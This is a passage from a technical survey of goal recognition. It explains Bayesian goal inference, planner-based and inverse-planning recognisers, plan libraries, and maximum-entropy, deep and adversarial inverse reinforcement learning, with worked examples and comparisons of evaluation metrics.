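# Learning agents' decision models for goal recognition with inverse reinforcement learning and deep learning

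## What goal recognition is and which models it needs

Goal recognition is the task of inferring which of several candidate goals an agent is pursuing from part of its behaviour. It is a branch of artificial intelligence that grew out of plan recognition, which tries to reconstruct an agent's whole plan. Its applications include smart homes, help for people with disabilities and safety at work. The agent being observed is called the actor, and the system that observes it and infers its goal is called the recogniser.

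As an example of goal recognition, Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi (2022), in *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, describe a service robot that should fetch the right utensils for a person who is cooking, without interrupting to ask what the dish will be. Ramírez and Geffner (2011), in *Goal Recognition over POMDPs*, simulated a kitchen with five possible dishes and four ingredients placed at random in two cupboards. (POMDPs are decision problems in which the agent cannot observe the whole state of the world.) If the cook opens one cupboard, takes out flour and walks to the other, several dishes still fit. The robot has to narrow them down from these few steps, because its help is most useful before the dish is obvious.

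### The task in symbols

*A Survey on Model-Free Goal Recognition* (Amado, Shainkopf and colleagues, 2024) defines a goal recognition problem as a tuple ⟨M, s_I, G, Ω⟩. M is a model of the environment and the actions possible in it, s_I is the start state, G is the set of candidate goals, and Ω is the sequence of observations. In the kitchen, s_I records where everything is before cooking begins, G is the list of dishes, and Ω contains the actions, states or both that the robot's camera picks up, usually with gaps. The true goal must be in G, because the recogniser will name one of the five listed dishes even if the cook is making a sixth.

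An answer can take the form of a set of goals that fit the observations. Meneguzzi and Pereira (2021), in *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning*, point out the weakness of this: with faulty observations the set may be empty, and with very few it may contain every candidate. A probability for each goal is more useful, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

P(g | Ω) = P(Ω | g) · P(g) / Σ P(Ω | g′) · P(g′)

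The sum over all candidate goals g′ makes the probabilities add up to one. P(g) is the prior, the probability of the goal before any observation. P(Ω | g) is the likelihood, the probability of the observations Ω if the actor is pursuing g. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) made the prior part of the problem's definition, and much of the later work differs mainly in how it obtains the likelihood.

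### Action model, decision model and prior

The likelihood hides two separate pieces of knowledge. Take a complete run of behaviour τ, in which the actor passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on by taking actions a₀, a₁ and so on. Its probability under goal g is a product over the steps:

P(τ | g) = Π π_g(aₜ | sₜ) · p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The first factor is the probability that an actor with goal g chooses this action in this state. It comes from the decision model, which describes how the actor chooses. The second factor is the probability that the action has this result. It comes from the action model, which describes what each action requires and changes. When the observations have gaps, the recogniser must sum P(τ | g) over all complete runs that contain the observed steps in the order they were observed.

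A small invented case makes the dependence visible. A cook is making either pancakes or soup. There are two cupboards, and the cook pulls out whichever pan is on top. For pancakes the cook goes to the left cupboard with probability 0.8, for soup with probability 0.3 (the decision model). The top pan is a frying pan with probability 0.9 on the left and 0.1 on the right (the action model). The robot misses the reaching and observes only the result, a frying pan on the hob. The likelihoods are then

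- pancakes: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74
- soup: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

With equal priors, the probability of pancakes is 0.74 / 1.08, or about 0.69. If the pans are rearranged so that each cupboard yields a frying pan half the time, both likelihoods become 0.5, and finding a frying pan gives no information about the dish. The same is true if the pans stay where they were but the cook always starts with the right-hand cupboard, whatever the dish. If both models are unchanged but the household eats soup three times as often as pancakes, the probability of pancakes drops to 0.42.

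If the recogniser observes every state and every action, the factor p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) is the same for all goals and cancels in Bayes' rule. A recogniser with a good decision model then does not need a separate action model. Recognisers with hand-written models rarely benefit from this, because they derive the decision model by running a planner, which needs the action model.

Ramírez and Geffner give an example in which all the ingredients matter. An agent wants item A, item B or both, with priors 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Item A is in drawer 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise in drawer 2. Item B is in drawer 1 with probability only 0.1. The agent overlooks an item in front of it one time in five. After it opens drawer 1, then drawer 2, then drawer 1 again, the probabilities of the three goals become 0.53, 0.31 and 0.16. Opening drawer 1 first is an odd choice for an agent looking for B. Going back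 to drawer 1 makes sense mainly because the model allows the agent to overlook items.

Most recognisers base their decision model on the assumption that the actor behaves optimally or nearly so. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, give an example of how this can fail. A person leaves home for either a grocery to the north-east or a workplace to the south-east. Two routes to the grocery take equally long, but this person nearly always takes the northern one, past a park. Today the person sets off due east. A recogniser that assumes only efficient walking rates both destinations equally likely, since east is an efficient start for either. A recogniser that has learned the person's habit infers the workplace, using the same map and the same model of the effects of walking.

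In *What's the Context?*, Masters and Vered (2021) reviewed the assumptions behind recognisers with explicit models. They found that the default assumption is that the actor and the recogniser share one model, including its costs. An actor whose costs differ from the model's may therefore look irrational even when it is perfectly efficient by its own costs.

The prior gets the least attention. According to Meneguzzi and Pereira, most approaches set it equal for all goals, which leaves them open to deception. Masters and Vered note that "equal priors" is ambiguous because the priors may stay equal throughout or may start equal and change with each new observation, and the two can give different results.

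### Markov decision processes

Most learned decision models rest on the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent acting step by step. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function p(s′ | s, a) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function r(s, a, s′) giving the number the agent collects at each step. Many versions add a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

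The transition function is an action model in probabilistic form. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, so a policy for each goal is a decision model. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected total future reward after taking action a in state s. Amado and colleagues, for instance, set the reward at 100 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. If the actor takes the shortest route, the step that completes the dish has a Q-value of 100, the step before it 90, and the one before that 81. The kitchen with five dishes becomes five decision processes that have the same states, actions and transitions and differ only in which finished dish gives the reward of 100.

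A common way to turn Q-values into action probabilities is to assume Boltzmann rationality, which means that the probability of an actor picking an action rises exponentially with the action's Q-value. Mistakes that lose a lot of value are therefore rarer than mistakes that lose little.

### Learning the models

Goal recognition is a problem whose answer is a goal or a probability for each goal. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and imitation learning, which often appear beside it, are ways of learning from demonstrations, or recorded runs of behaviour. IRL estimates a reward function that explains the demonstrations. Imitation learning produces a policy that reproduces them, with or without learning a reward function along the way. A reward function or policy alone doesn't identify what the person in the kitchen is cooking now, but a recogniser can compare the cook's movements with a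 policy learned from people making soup. Elhadad and colleagues use both methods in this way, training one policy per candidate goal and choosing the goal whose policy best matches the observed steps.

Decision models can also be learned without demonstrations by the actor. GRAQL, which Amado and colleagues built, learns a Q-function for each goal by trying out actions in a simulator. They argue that recognition doesn't require recovering the actor's rewards, because a policy or Q-function for each goal is enough. This saves a step, but the resulting model describes a learner trained on a reward that the designers chose. The actor may behave differently, as the walk past the park shows.

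In their 2024 survey, Amado and colleagues divide recognisers that start without a given model M into two classes. A model-approximate recogniser first obtains an approximation of M, by learning it from data or by starting from an incomplete version, and then uses it in place of M to solve the original problem. An agnostic recogniser infers a goal directly from observations. Most agnostic systems are neural networks trained on many runs with known goals to classify new runs by goal. The survey's table lists eight agnostic systems and fourteen model-approximate ones.

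The classes need different training data. A classifier needs many runs, and the systems in the survey generally assume that the actors in those runs behaved optimally or at least sensibly. A learned approximation of M also needs varied runs, since it offers few guarantees about transitions absent from the training data.

This division does not match the one between action model and decision model. The survey counts GRAQL as agnostic because it never represents how the environment works, yet its Q-functions are a decision model. The model-approximate systems include one from 2015 by Bisson and colleagues, which combines a plan library (a collection of recipes for reaching goals) with a neural network that learns how the actor decides, and one from 2019 by Pereira and colleagues, which learns the transition function, an action model. The boundary is not sharp even within the survey, which lists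 a 2023 system as model-approximate in the table but places it under the agnostic approaches in the text. Knowing which of the two models a system learned, and from whose behaviour, is a better guide to what it can get wrong than the survey's division.

### How recognisers are scored

Experimenters usually generate a run towards a known goal, hide part of it, and check what the recogniser returns. Observability is the share of the run that remains, typically 10, 30, 50, 70 or 100 per cent. The same percentage can leave different parts of the run visible. Amado and colleagues delete steps at random, so a 30 per cent sample may include the revealing last step. In their test of habitual routes, Elhadad and colleagues keep only the beginning of the run, which makes recognition harder when the paths to different goals start alike.

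"Noise" also has two meanings: observations of things that never happened, and inefficient behaviour that did happen. Masters and Vered recommend keeping the two apart, and robustness to one is not evidence of robustness to the other. Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming*, tested the first kind by adding one random false observation for every five real ones. The GRAQL experiments tested the second kind, with an actor that took two steps off the best path and then made a new plan from wherever it had ended up.

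Goal recognition is harder to score when several goals fit the observations equally well. In a block-stacking domain with 20 candidate goals, Meneguzzi and colleagues calculated that 10 per cent observability left, on average, 1.5 observations and 8.3 goals that fitted them equally well. Naming a single goal would go beyond what those observations support. The researchers therefore score a recogniser by comparing the goals it returns with the goals that fit, dividing the number in both sets by the number in either.

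Other measures are based only on the true goal. Recall is the share of problems in which the true goal is among those returned, and precision is the share of returned goals that are true. The F1-score is the harmonic mean of the two and ranges from 0 to 1. *Fact Probability Vector Based Goal Recognition* (2024) uses "precision" slightly differently, to mean the chance of picking the true goal at random from the returned set.

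Papers on goal recognition use "accuracy" for different measures. Ramírez and Geffner measured the share of problems in which the true goal was among the top-ranked ones, including ties, which later papers call accuracy but is the same number as recall. They also reported the average number of goals tied for the top rank. This second figure matters because in their block-stacking test at 10 per cent observability, the share was 1 but six goals tied on average. Amado and colleagues instead treat every candidate goal in every problem as a separate yes-or-no decision and measure the share that are correct, including wrong goals correctly rejected. With five candidates, a recogniser that names one wrong goal every time still scores 0.6, because it correctly rejects the other three wrong goals.

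The results for block-stacking at 10 per cent observability depend heavily on the choice of method. The planner-based method is Ramírez and Geffner's, and the GRAQL variant sums the Q-values of the observed steps.

| Recogniser | Recall (the older "accuracy") | Precision | F1-score | Accuracy over all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner-based | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| GRAQL, summed Q-values | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

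The two methods score equally on the older measure, but GRAQL is far ahead on the newer one because the planner-based method returned about four goals per problem. Lucky guessing among tied goals is unlikely to explain the lead. Picking one of four goals at random gives an expected precision and recall of 0.25, and so an F1-score of about 0.25, while returning all four gives 0.40. The Q-functions must therefore have distinguished goals that the planner left tied. Each row covers only ten problems, so a single problem changes recall by 0.1. The accuracy column needs extra care because the paper describes four candidates per problem, which fits GRAQL's figures, but the planner's figures fit only five.

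The number of candidate goals matters for the F1-score too. A recogniser that names one goal at random scores about 0.5 with two candidates and about 0.17 with six, so a score of 0.5 can indicate skill with six candidates but is no better than chance with two.

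## Recognising goals with hand-written models and an assumed rational actor

If an expert has written down what every action does, a planner (a program that finds a sequence of actions leading from a start state to a goal) can calculate the cost of pursuing each goal. Assuming that the actor avoids waste then makes it possible to convert those costs into likelihoods. This approach needs no record of the actor's past behaviour.

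### Testing each goal with a planner

Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, started with a strict version of this idea. They kept a candidate goal only if at least one optimal (lowest-cost) plan for it contained the observed actions in the observed order, with unobserved actions allowed in between.

To let a planner run this test, they turned the observations into extra goals. Each observed action gets a marker, a fact that becomes true only when the actor performs that action after all the earlier observed ones. The planner finds the lowest cost of reaching the candidate goal alone and the lowest cost of reaching it together with all the markers. If the two costs are equal, the goal remains a candidate.

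In one example, an agent starts with a tower of the blocks S, T, A, R, E and Y, from top to bottom, and wants to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". The recogniser sees the agent lift T off A, lift R off E and then pick T up from the table. This leaves "tray" as the only possible goal, because "year" has no T and the T in "yeast" sits at the bottom, so picking it up again would be wasted effort for either word.

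The test does not rank the goals it keeps, and one wasted step can eliminate the true goal. Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 paper describes a walker on an 11-by-11 grid with six possible destinations, A to F, who takes a roundabout path to E. No optimal plan for any destination fits that path, so the 2009 test eliminates all six.

### From cost differences to probabilities

The 2010 method replaces the yes-or-no test with two costs for each goal g. The planner finds c(g, Ω), the cost of the cheapest plan that contains the observations Ω, and c(g, ¬Ω), the cost of the cheapest plan that does not. Ramírez and Geffner assume that the probability of each alternative falls exponentially with its cost. The actor must do one or the other, so the two probabilities add up to one, and the likelihood becomes a logistic function of the cost difference:

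P(Ω | g) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ)), where Δ = c(g, Ω) − c(g, ¬Ω)

The constant β, which is positive, sets how strongly the actor avoids extra cost. Take two goals with equal priors and β = 1:

| Goal | Cheapest plan with the observations | Cheapest plan without them | Difference Δ | Likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| B | 14 | 12 | +2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

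Behaving as observed lowers the plan cost by two units for an actor who wants A and raises it by two for an actor who wants B. The likelihoods add up to one here, so Bayes' rule leaves them unchanged. With β = 0.5 the probability of A would be 0.73, and with β = 2 it would be 0.98. Only the difference in cost between the two plans for each goal matters, so the answer would be the same if the plans for B cost 40 and 38.

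The comparison with plans that avoid the observations can separate goals that the 2009 test leaves tied. Suppose a walker who can move only horizontally or vertically takes a first step up. Destination M is directly above the starting point, and L and R are above it to either side. The step is on an optimal path to all three. Starting sideways would add two steps to the route to M, because the walker would have to come back, but an optimal route to L or R can also start sideways. The differences are therefore −2 for M and 0 for the others, so with equal priors and β = 1 the probability of M is 0.47 and that of L and R 0.27 each.

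On the grid where the walker takes a roundabout route, the method ranks goals A, B and C highest up to step 3, C and D after step 7, and E alone after step 11.

Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge that their formula uses an approximation that can distort the result. It considers only the best plan that contains the observations and the best plan that doesn't, and ignores how many others there are. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one contains the observations, the likelihood should be 0.25, but the formula gives 0.5.

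### Inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, scored behaviour step by step instead. They modelled the actor's world as a Markov decision process in which every step has a cost until the actor reaches the goal, and they assumed Boltzmann rationality:

π_g(a | s) = e^(βQ_g(s, a)) / Σ e^(βQ_g(s, a′))

Here Q_g(s, a) is minus the expected cost of taking action a in state s and then continuing to goal g, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. Multiplying these probabilities over the observed steps gives the likelihood of the observations under goal g, which Bayes' rule combines with the goal's prior probability to give its posterior. The constant β again sets how sharply an action's probability falls as its expected cost rises. An action worth two units less than the best one is 0.02 times as likely as the best when β = 2, and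 0.37 times as likely when β = 0.5.

The drawback is that the recogniser needs a Q-value for every state, action and goal. Ramírez and Geffner also point out that this method needs observations of every step up to the present, whereas theirs allows gaps.

To explain how people recognise goals, Baker and colleagues showed 16 volunteers animations of a dot moving across a grid towards one of three marked goals, past a wall that sometimes had a gap in it, and asked how likely each goal was. The volunteers considered the routes the dot had not taken. If it went around a wall with a gap, they lowered their rating of the goal behind the gap, because a dot heading there would have gone straight through. The inverse planning model gives the same result, since going around has a low Q-value for that goal only when the gap exists.

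### Plan libraries

An older family of recognisers uses a plan library of hand-written recipes. Geib, Maraist and Goldman (2008) describe one, called Yappr, in *A New Probabilistic Plan Recognition Algorithm Based on String Rewriting*. Its library resembles a grammar, with rules that break goals into subtasks and subtasks into actions, and constraints on their order. Yappr builds every explanation of the observed actions, each a set of goals with partly completed recipes that together account for those actions.

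The weight of an explanation is the product of the prior probabilities of its goals, the probability of each choice between recipes, and the probability of choosing each step from those available at the time. The probability of a goal is the total weight of the explanations that include it, divided by the total weight of all explanations. Because an explanation can include several goals, Yappr can track the goals of a person who is minding a child, doing the laundry and cleaning the kitchen at once.

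The choice probabilities are a decision model. Geib and colleagues made them all equal for simplicity and to save computation. In *Using a Recursive Neural Network to Learn an Agent’s Decision Model*, Bisson, Larochelle and Kabanza report that two related recognisers, PHATT and DOPLAR, also make them equal by default. They regard the need to define these probabilities as a key limitation.

Giving each method for a goal equal probability makes the result depend on how many methods the expert listed in the library. If the library lists two ways to make tea, with a kettle or in a microwave, each gets a probability of 0.5. Adding a samovar lowers the kettle's probability to a third, so filling a kettle becomes weaker evidence for tea even though nobody in the household has changed their behaviour.

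Ramírez and Geffner (2016), in *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing*, showed how to translate plan libraries into planning domains, so that their planner-based recogniser can also use the recipes in those libraries.

### What the expert supplies and what it buys

*A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning* describes each action in the most common kind of domain by its name, preconditions, effects and cost. Picking up a ball, for instance, has the precondition that the robot is where the ball is and the effect that the robot is holding it. The expert also supplies the start state, the candidate goals, their priors and a value for β.

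In return, the recogniser can handle goals and start states it has never encountered, without training data. If a household takes up a new dish that needs only actions already in the model, the expert adds it to the list of goals and the planner computes its costs. If someone rearranges the cupboards, only the start state changes.

A person can also check the reasoning by comparing the two plans the planner returns for each goal to see which detour made that goal less likely. Extra knowledge is easy to add by hand. For example, if a camera would certainly catch anyone opening the oven, Ramírez and Geffner suggest deleting that action from the domain until the camera sees it. This rules out every plan that relies on the oven having been opened unseen.

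However, writing the domain takes work. For their 2010 tests, Ramírez and Geffner converted three plan libraries by hand. The model of a kitchen with only three candidate goals (breakfast, lunch and dinner) needed 63 actions, and that of a computer network under attack needed up to 180. If the expert forgets an action or describes it wrongly, this distorts the costs of every plan that should contain it.

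The planner is also slow. It has to run twice for each goal and, as Bisson and colleagues note, repeat both runs after each new observation. In the block-stacking test, 20 candidate words required 40 planning problems, which took an optimal planner between 20 and 35 minutes. A planner that stopped at the first plan it found took 53 seconds, but its plan costs were unreliable. With 10 per cent of the actions observed, the true word was never among its top-ranked goals, and even with every action observed it was missing in 27 per cent of problems.

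More computing power would make the method faster, but it would not correct a wrong assumption about the actor. Suppose someone always takes a detour on the way to work that adds three units of cost. With β = 1, the likelihood of that detour given the true goal is about 0.05 on the first morning and on the hundredth, because the method keeps no record of earlier mornings. When two routes have equal cost, as in the walk past the park, each gets a likelihood of 0.5, whichever one the person prefers.

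### Relaxing the assumption of optimality

Experiments by Baker and colleagues show the limits of the first fix, the constant β. A model that assumed one fixed goal could treat a detour only as noise. It matched the volunteers' judgements best with β = 0.5, which is so low that each step counted as only weak evidence of the goal. When the dot went around the wall as if heading for one goal and then turned clearly towards another, the volunteers immediately switched to the second goal, but the model still rated the first as more likely.

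Baker and colleagues therefore tried richer models of goals. One let the actor change goals after any step, with a small probability, and another allowed a subgoal on the way. The correlations with the volunteers' judgements were 0.82 for the fixed goal, 0.93 with subgoals and 0.97 with changing goals. A simple rule that used only the dot's latest move reached 0.96, so most of the animations did not distinguish careful inference from this shortcut. The exceptions were those where the latest move was ambiguous but the earlier path was not.

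In another experiment, volunteers saw the dot's whole path and judged what its goal had been at an earlier point. The fixed-goal model's score dropped to 0.57, while the changing-goal model scored 0.95 and the simple rule 0.91. All these figures measure agreement with human observers, so a recogniser can score well and still be wrong about the actor's goal.

A model that lets the goal change can explain a detour that a model with only β would treat as noise, but the explanation may be false. For example, it may infer a change of mind in a person who always walks past the park. The idea has also had little influence. Masters and Vered found in 2021 that most recognisers still assumed a fixed goal.

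### Several plans for each goal

Recognisers can also depend too heavily on one way of reaching a goal. Adding the probabilities of several plans, instead of using only one optimal plan, would correct the error in the case of the four equal plans, but the planner would have to find all four.

Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, applied the idea to the test data. The standard benchmarks take their runs from a few similar planners and treat each run as a separate problem, so a recogniser may score well because it suits those planners' behaviour. The researchers used a planner that returns the best few plans to generate five for each goal, then measured the share of the five from which a recogniser identified the goal.

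One tested recogniser relies on landmarks, the facts or actions that every plan for a goal must include. In a block-stacking example with half the actions deleted, it found the right goal for only one of five plans. Across the whole benchmark, with 10 per cent of the actions observed, its precision was 57 per cent if success on one of five plans was enough, and 13 per cent if it had to succeed on all five. With every action observed, the figures were 95 and 93 per cent.

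Abdelwahed and colleagues conclude that the recogniser has a planner bias, but their comparison with the old benchmark is weak evidence for this. At 10 per cent observability, accuracy over all candidates was 85 per cent on the old data. On the new data, it was 82 per cent when at least three of the five plans had to succeed and 76 per cent when all five did. Requiring all five to succeed would lower the score even without bias. The researchers also deleted actions at random from each plan, so some failures may be due to which actions were missing rather than to differences between the plans.

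The new data make a better test of recognisers but do not change the recognisers. Since all five are among the lowest-cost plans, the test contains no high-cost habits or mistakes.

### Combining recipes with probabilities

Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, combined the recipes of a plan library with the preconditions and effects of a planning domain. Their model of the actor has three stages:

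1. The actor breaks the goal down into actions by choosing recipes, with cheaper recipes more likely under a Boltzmann rule.
2. The actor puts the actions in order, picking at random among those possible at each moment.
3. The recogniser sees some of the actions carried out so far, without knowing how much of the plan remains.

A planner finds one plan that fits the observations and one that need not fit them. The ratio of their probabilities under this model approximates the likelihood. To save time, Zhang and colleagues compute the likelihood only for the first five goals for which the planner finds a fitting plan.

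They tested the recogniser on a kitchen domain with more than 1,000 possible meals and compared it with a 2018 recogniser by Höller and colleagues, which returns a single goal without a probability. The table gives the percentage of problems solved when the recogniser received every action up to a certain point.

| Share of the run observed | New recogniser, top goal correct | New recogniser, true goal in top three | 2018 recogniser, goal correct |
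|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.5 | 19.8 | 6.0 |
| 40% | 44.0 | 71.8 | 32.6 |
| 60% | 75.5 | 97.4 | 80.9 |
| 80% | 80.3 | 96.3 | 91.5 |

The new recogniser is better than the older one early in a run, when help is most useful, but its first choice is worse from 60 per cent of the run onwards. It also takes 23.9 seconds per problem, compared with 5.1 for the older recogniser. In a second domain, disaster response, the new recogniser had the true goal among its top three guesses in 65 per cent of problems after a tenth of the run. The older recogniser, which had only one guess, was right in 30 per cent.

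The late losses in accuracy in the kitchen domain come from the decision model. For these tests, Zhang and colleagues gave all recipes the same cost, which made every choice between them equally likely, as in Yappr. But the actor in the test data was a planner that minimised cost. When the researchers instead ranked the same five goals by cost difference, which is closer to how the actor behaved, the top goal was correct in 91.3 per cent of problems at the 80 per cent mark, up from 80.3 per cent. The true goal had already been among the five but was ranked too low.

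The three-stage model can in principle also tolerate stray actions that belong to no recipe for the goal, unlike the 2018 recogniser. Zhang and colleagues tested the 2018 recogniser by adding one stray action to a run in which the actor was making spaghetti carbonara. When the added action was pouring milk into a second pan, the recogniser inferred that the actor was also making vanilla pudding. When it was putting spaghetti into a third pan, the recogniser found no explanation. They could not run the same test on their own recogniser because they had no planner that could insert actions from outside the recipes.

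## Learning the actor's reward by inverse reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues' recogniser lost accuracy because it assumed the wrong preferences between recipes. A recogniser with records of past behaviour can instead estimate the actor's preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does this by estimating the actor's reward function. IRL still assumes that the actor tends to choose actions that lead to high reward, but an expert no longer has to say what the actor finds rewarding.

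### Maximum-entropy IRL

Many later methods build on a version of IRL that Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed to model the routes of taxi drivers. They describe each state by features, such as the type of road or the number of lanes. The reward of a complete run τ is a weighted sum of its feature totals:

R(τ) = θ · f(τ)

Here f(τ) lists how much of each feature the run contains, and θ holds one weight per feature. The method has to learn these weights.

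Averaging each feature's total over the demonstrations gives f̃. Abbeel and Ng showed in 2004 that if the reward is a weighted sum of these features, a learner with the same averages earns as much reward as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are. But many behaviours share the same averages. For example, a driver who makes one left turn on every trip has the same average as a driver who alternates between none and two.

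Ziebart and colleagues choose the probability distribution over runs that has the highest entropy, −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), among all those that match the averages. This is the most evenly spread distribution that fits, so it adds no preference that the feature averages don't require. Solving the problem with one Lagrange multiplier per feature gives log P(τ) = θ · f(τ) + constant, where the multipliers are the weights θ. Therefore

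P(τ | θ) = e^(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of e^(θ · f(τ)) over all possible runs. Runs with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a run about 2.7 times as likely.

To find the weights, the method maximises the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations, L(θ) = θ · f̃ − log Z(θ). The derivative of log Z(θ) is the average feature total that the model itself expects, so the gradient is

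∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(τ | θ) f(τ)

The gradient of L is the observed feature count minus the expected one. If drivers use motorways more than the model predicts, the weight on motorways rises. When actions have deterministic outcomes, L has no suboptimal local maxima where the search could get stuck.

The expected counts involve far too many runs to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute them in two passes. The backward pass starts at the goal g and gives each state s a number Z_g(s), the sum of e^(reward) over all ways of getting from s to g. If action a leads from s to s′, then

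π_g(a | s) = e^(r(s)) · Z_g(s′) / Z_g(s)

The forward pass starts at the initial state, follows these probabilities and adds up the expected visits to each state. Multiplying these visits by the state features gives the expected feature counts.

The backward pass therefore already turns the reward into a policy. This Boltzmann policy values each action by all its continuations, not only the best one. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. A policy based on the best continuation gives each first road a probability of 0.5, so the three routes get 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Maximum-entropy IRL gives each route a probability of one third. It also avoids the error in Ramírez and Geffner's formula for goals with several equally good plans, because Z counts all of those plans.

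*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of route and activity choice, explains that transport economists' "recursive logit" model of drivers' choices at successive junctions uses the same recursion. Under the model's assumptions, multiplying the probabilities of each choice gives exactly the exponential formula for the whole route.

The formula needs a correction when actions have uncertain results. Ziebart and colleagues multiply it by the transition probabilities, an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, makes each choice depend only on what has happened so far.

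### A worked example

Take the person who walks to the grocery past a park. Two routes are equally long, and the person takes the park route on nine trips out of ten. The model has two features, the length of the route and whether it passes the park. Because the lengths are equal, their contribution cancels from the ratio of the two probabilities:

P(park route) / P(other route) = e^(θ_park) = 9, so θ_park = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

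Gradient ascent reaches the same answer. With both weights at zero, the model assigns probability 0.5 to trips that include the park, but 0.9 of the demonstrated trips include it. The gradient for the park weight is the difference, 0.4, so the weight rises until the two figures match. The gradient for the length weight is always zero because every trip has the same length, so the data don't determine that weight.

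This matters when the environment changes. Suppose building work makes the park route one unit longer, and the weight on length is −1. The ratio falls from 9 to 9 × e^(−1) ≈ 3.3, and the reward model predicts the park route with probability 0.77, while a policy copied from the old trips still gives 0.9. But the reward model's prediction depends on the length weight, which the grocery trips did not determine. With a weight of −3, the probability would be 0.31, and with a weight of 0 it would remain 0.9.

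Other trips could settle the matter. If the person takes the shorter of two routes without a park 73 per cent of the time when the difference is one unit, the weight on length is −1. Demonstrations are therefore most useful when they include choices in which the features differ.

### From a reward to a probability for each goal

To use the reward for goal recognition, the recogniser runs the backward pass once for each candidate goal g to get a policy π_g. It then proceeds as in inverse planning.

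Suppose the person sets off east. Only the route without the park starts that way, so the likelihood of this move is 0.1 if the goal is the grocery. Assume it is 0.5 if the goal is the workplace. With equal priors, the probability of the workplace is 0.5 / 0.6, or 0.83. After the building work, with a weight of −1 on length, the likelihood for the grocery rises to 0.23 and the probability of the workplace drops to 0.68. A recogniser that used the copied policy would still give the workplace a probability of 0.83.

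Ziebart and colleagues give a compact formula for a driver who has travelled from A to B:

P(g | path from A to B) ∝ P(g) · Z_g(B) / Z_g(A)

The reward collected along the way is the same for every destination, so it cancels. The remaining ratio compares the routes still open from B with all the routes that were open at A. Driving towards g raises this ratio and driving away lowers it. As in Ramírez and Geffner's method, a destination is not penalised just for being far away.

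Ziebart and colleagues used data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose cabs recorded more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, which served as states, and the features covered road type, speed, lanes and turns. They assumed that drivers weigh these features the same way wherever they are going, so they learned one set of weights for all destinations, which meant that data from trips to the airport could also help predict trips to the station.

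In one test, the model was given the destination and predicted the route. Its most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took. Always predicting the fastest route gave 72.4 per cent, and a learned model based on the best continuation gave 77.3 per cent. So most of the gain came from learning the weights rather than from the maximum-entropy formula.

In another test, the model had to infer which of five places in the city the driver was heading for. Ziebart and colleagues plot its accuracy over roughly the first 40 per cent of the route, but do not compare it with any other recogniser. In the one case they show in detail, a driver heads west, which makes the three eastern destinations improbable. The choice between the other two depends mainly on the prior, which came from how often each destination appeared in the training data.

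### Neural reward functions

A weighted sum of features cannot express preferences that depend on combinations of those features. For example, a person may like walking through the park by day but avoid it after dark. A separate weight for darkness doesn't help, because it changes the reward equally for the route through the park and the route around it. The modeler would have to think of adding "park after dark" as a feature.

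*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that takes a state's features and outputs its reward. For each state, the method subtracts the number of visits the model expects from the number in the demonstrations. If walkers entered the park 0.9 times per trip and the model expected 0.5, the error signal for the park is +0.4. The only added step in training is backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, which converts these signals into changes to the network's weights. With a single linear layer, the method is the same as the original one by Ziebart and colleagues.

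Networks that take a state and its surroundings as input can also learn their own features from a grid map. Wulfmeier and colleagues' method matched the best earlier methods on existing benchmarks and did better than them on a new benchmark in which the true reward depended on complex interactions between features. However, L may now have local maxima that are not global, and the method still has to solve the whole decision process again after every reward update. It also requires a known transition function.

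### Adversarial IRL

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), from Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoids both requirements. It trains a policy by trial and error in the environment or a simulator, and alongside it a discriminator, a network that estimates whether a step came from the demonstrations or from the policy. The discriminator has a fixed form:

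D(s, a) = e^(f(s, a)) / (e^(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

Only f is learned here, since π(a | s) is the current policy's own probability for the action. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The discriminator learns to tell demonstrated steps (D close to 1) from the policy's steps (D close to 0).
2. The policy learns to maximise log D − log(1 − D), which works out as f(s, a) − log π(a | s).

Suppose f for turning towards the park has reached log 0.9, while the policy turns that way only half the time. Then D = 0.9 / 1.4 ≈ 0.64, and the policy receives a reward of log(0.9 / 0.5) ≈ 0.59 for the turn, so it makes the turn more often. Once the probability of the turn is 0.9, D is 0.5 and the reward is zero.

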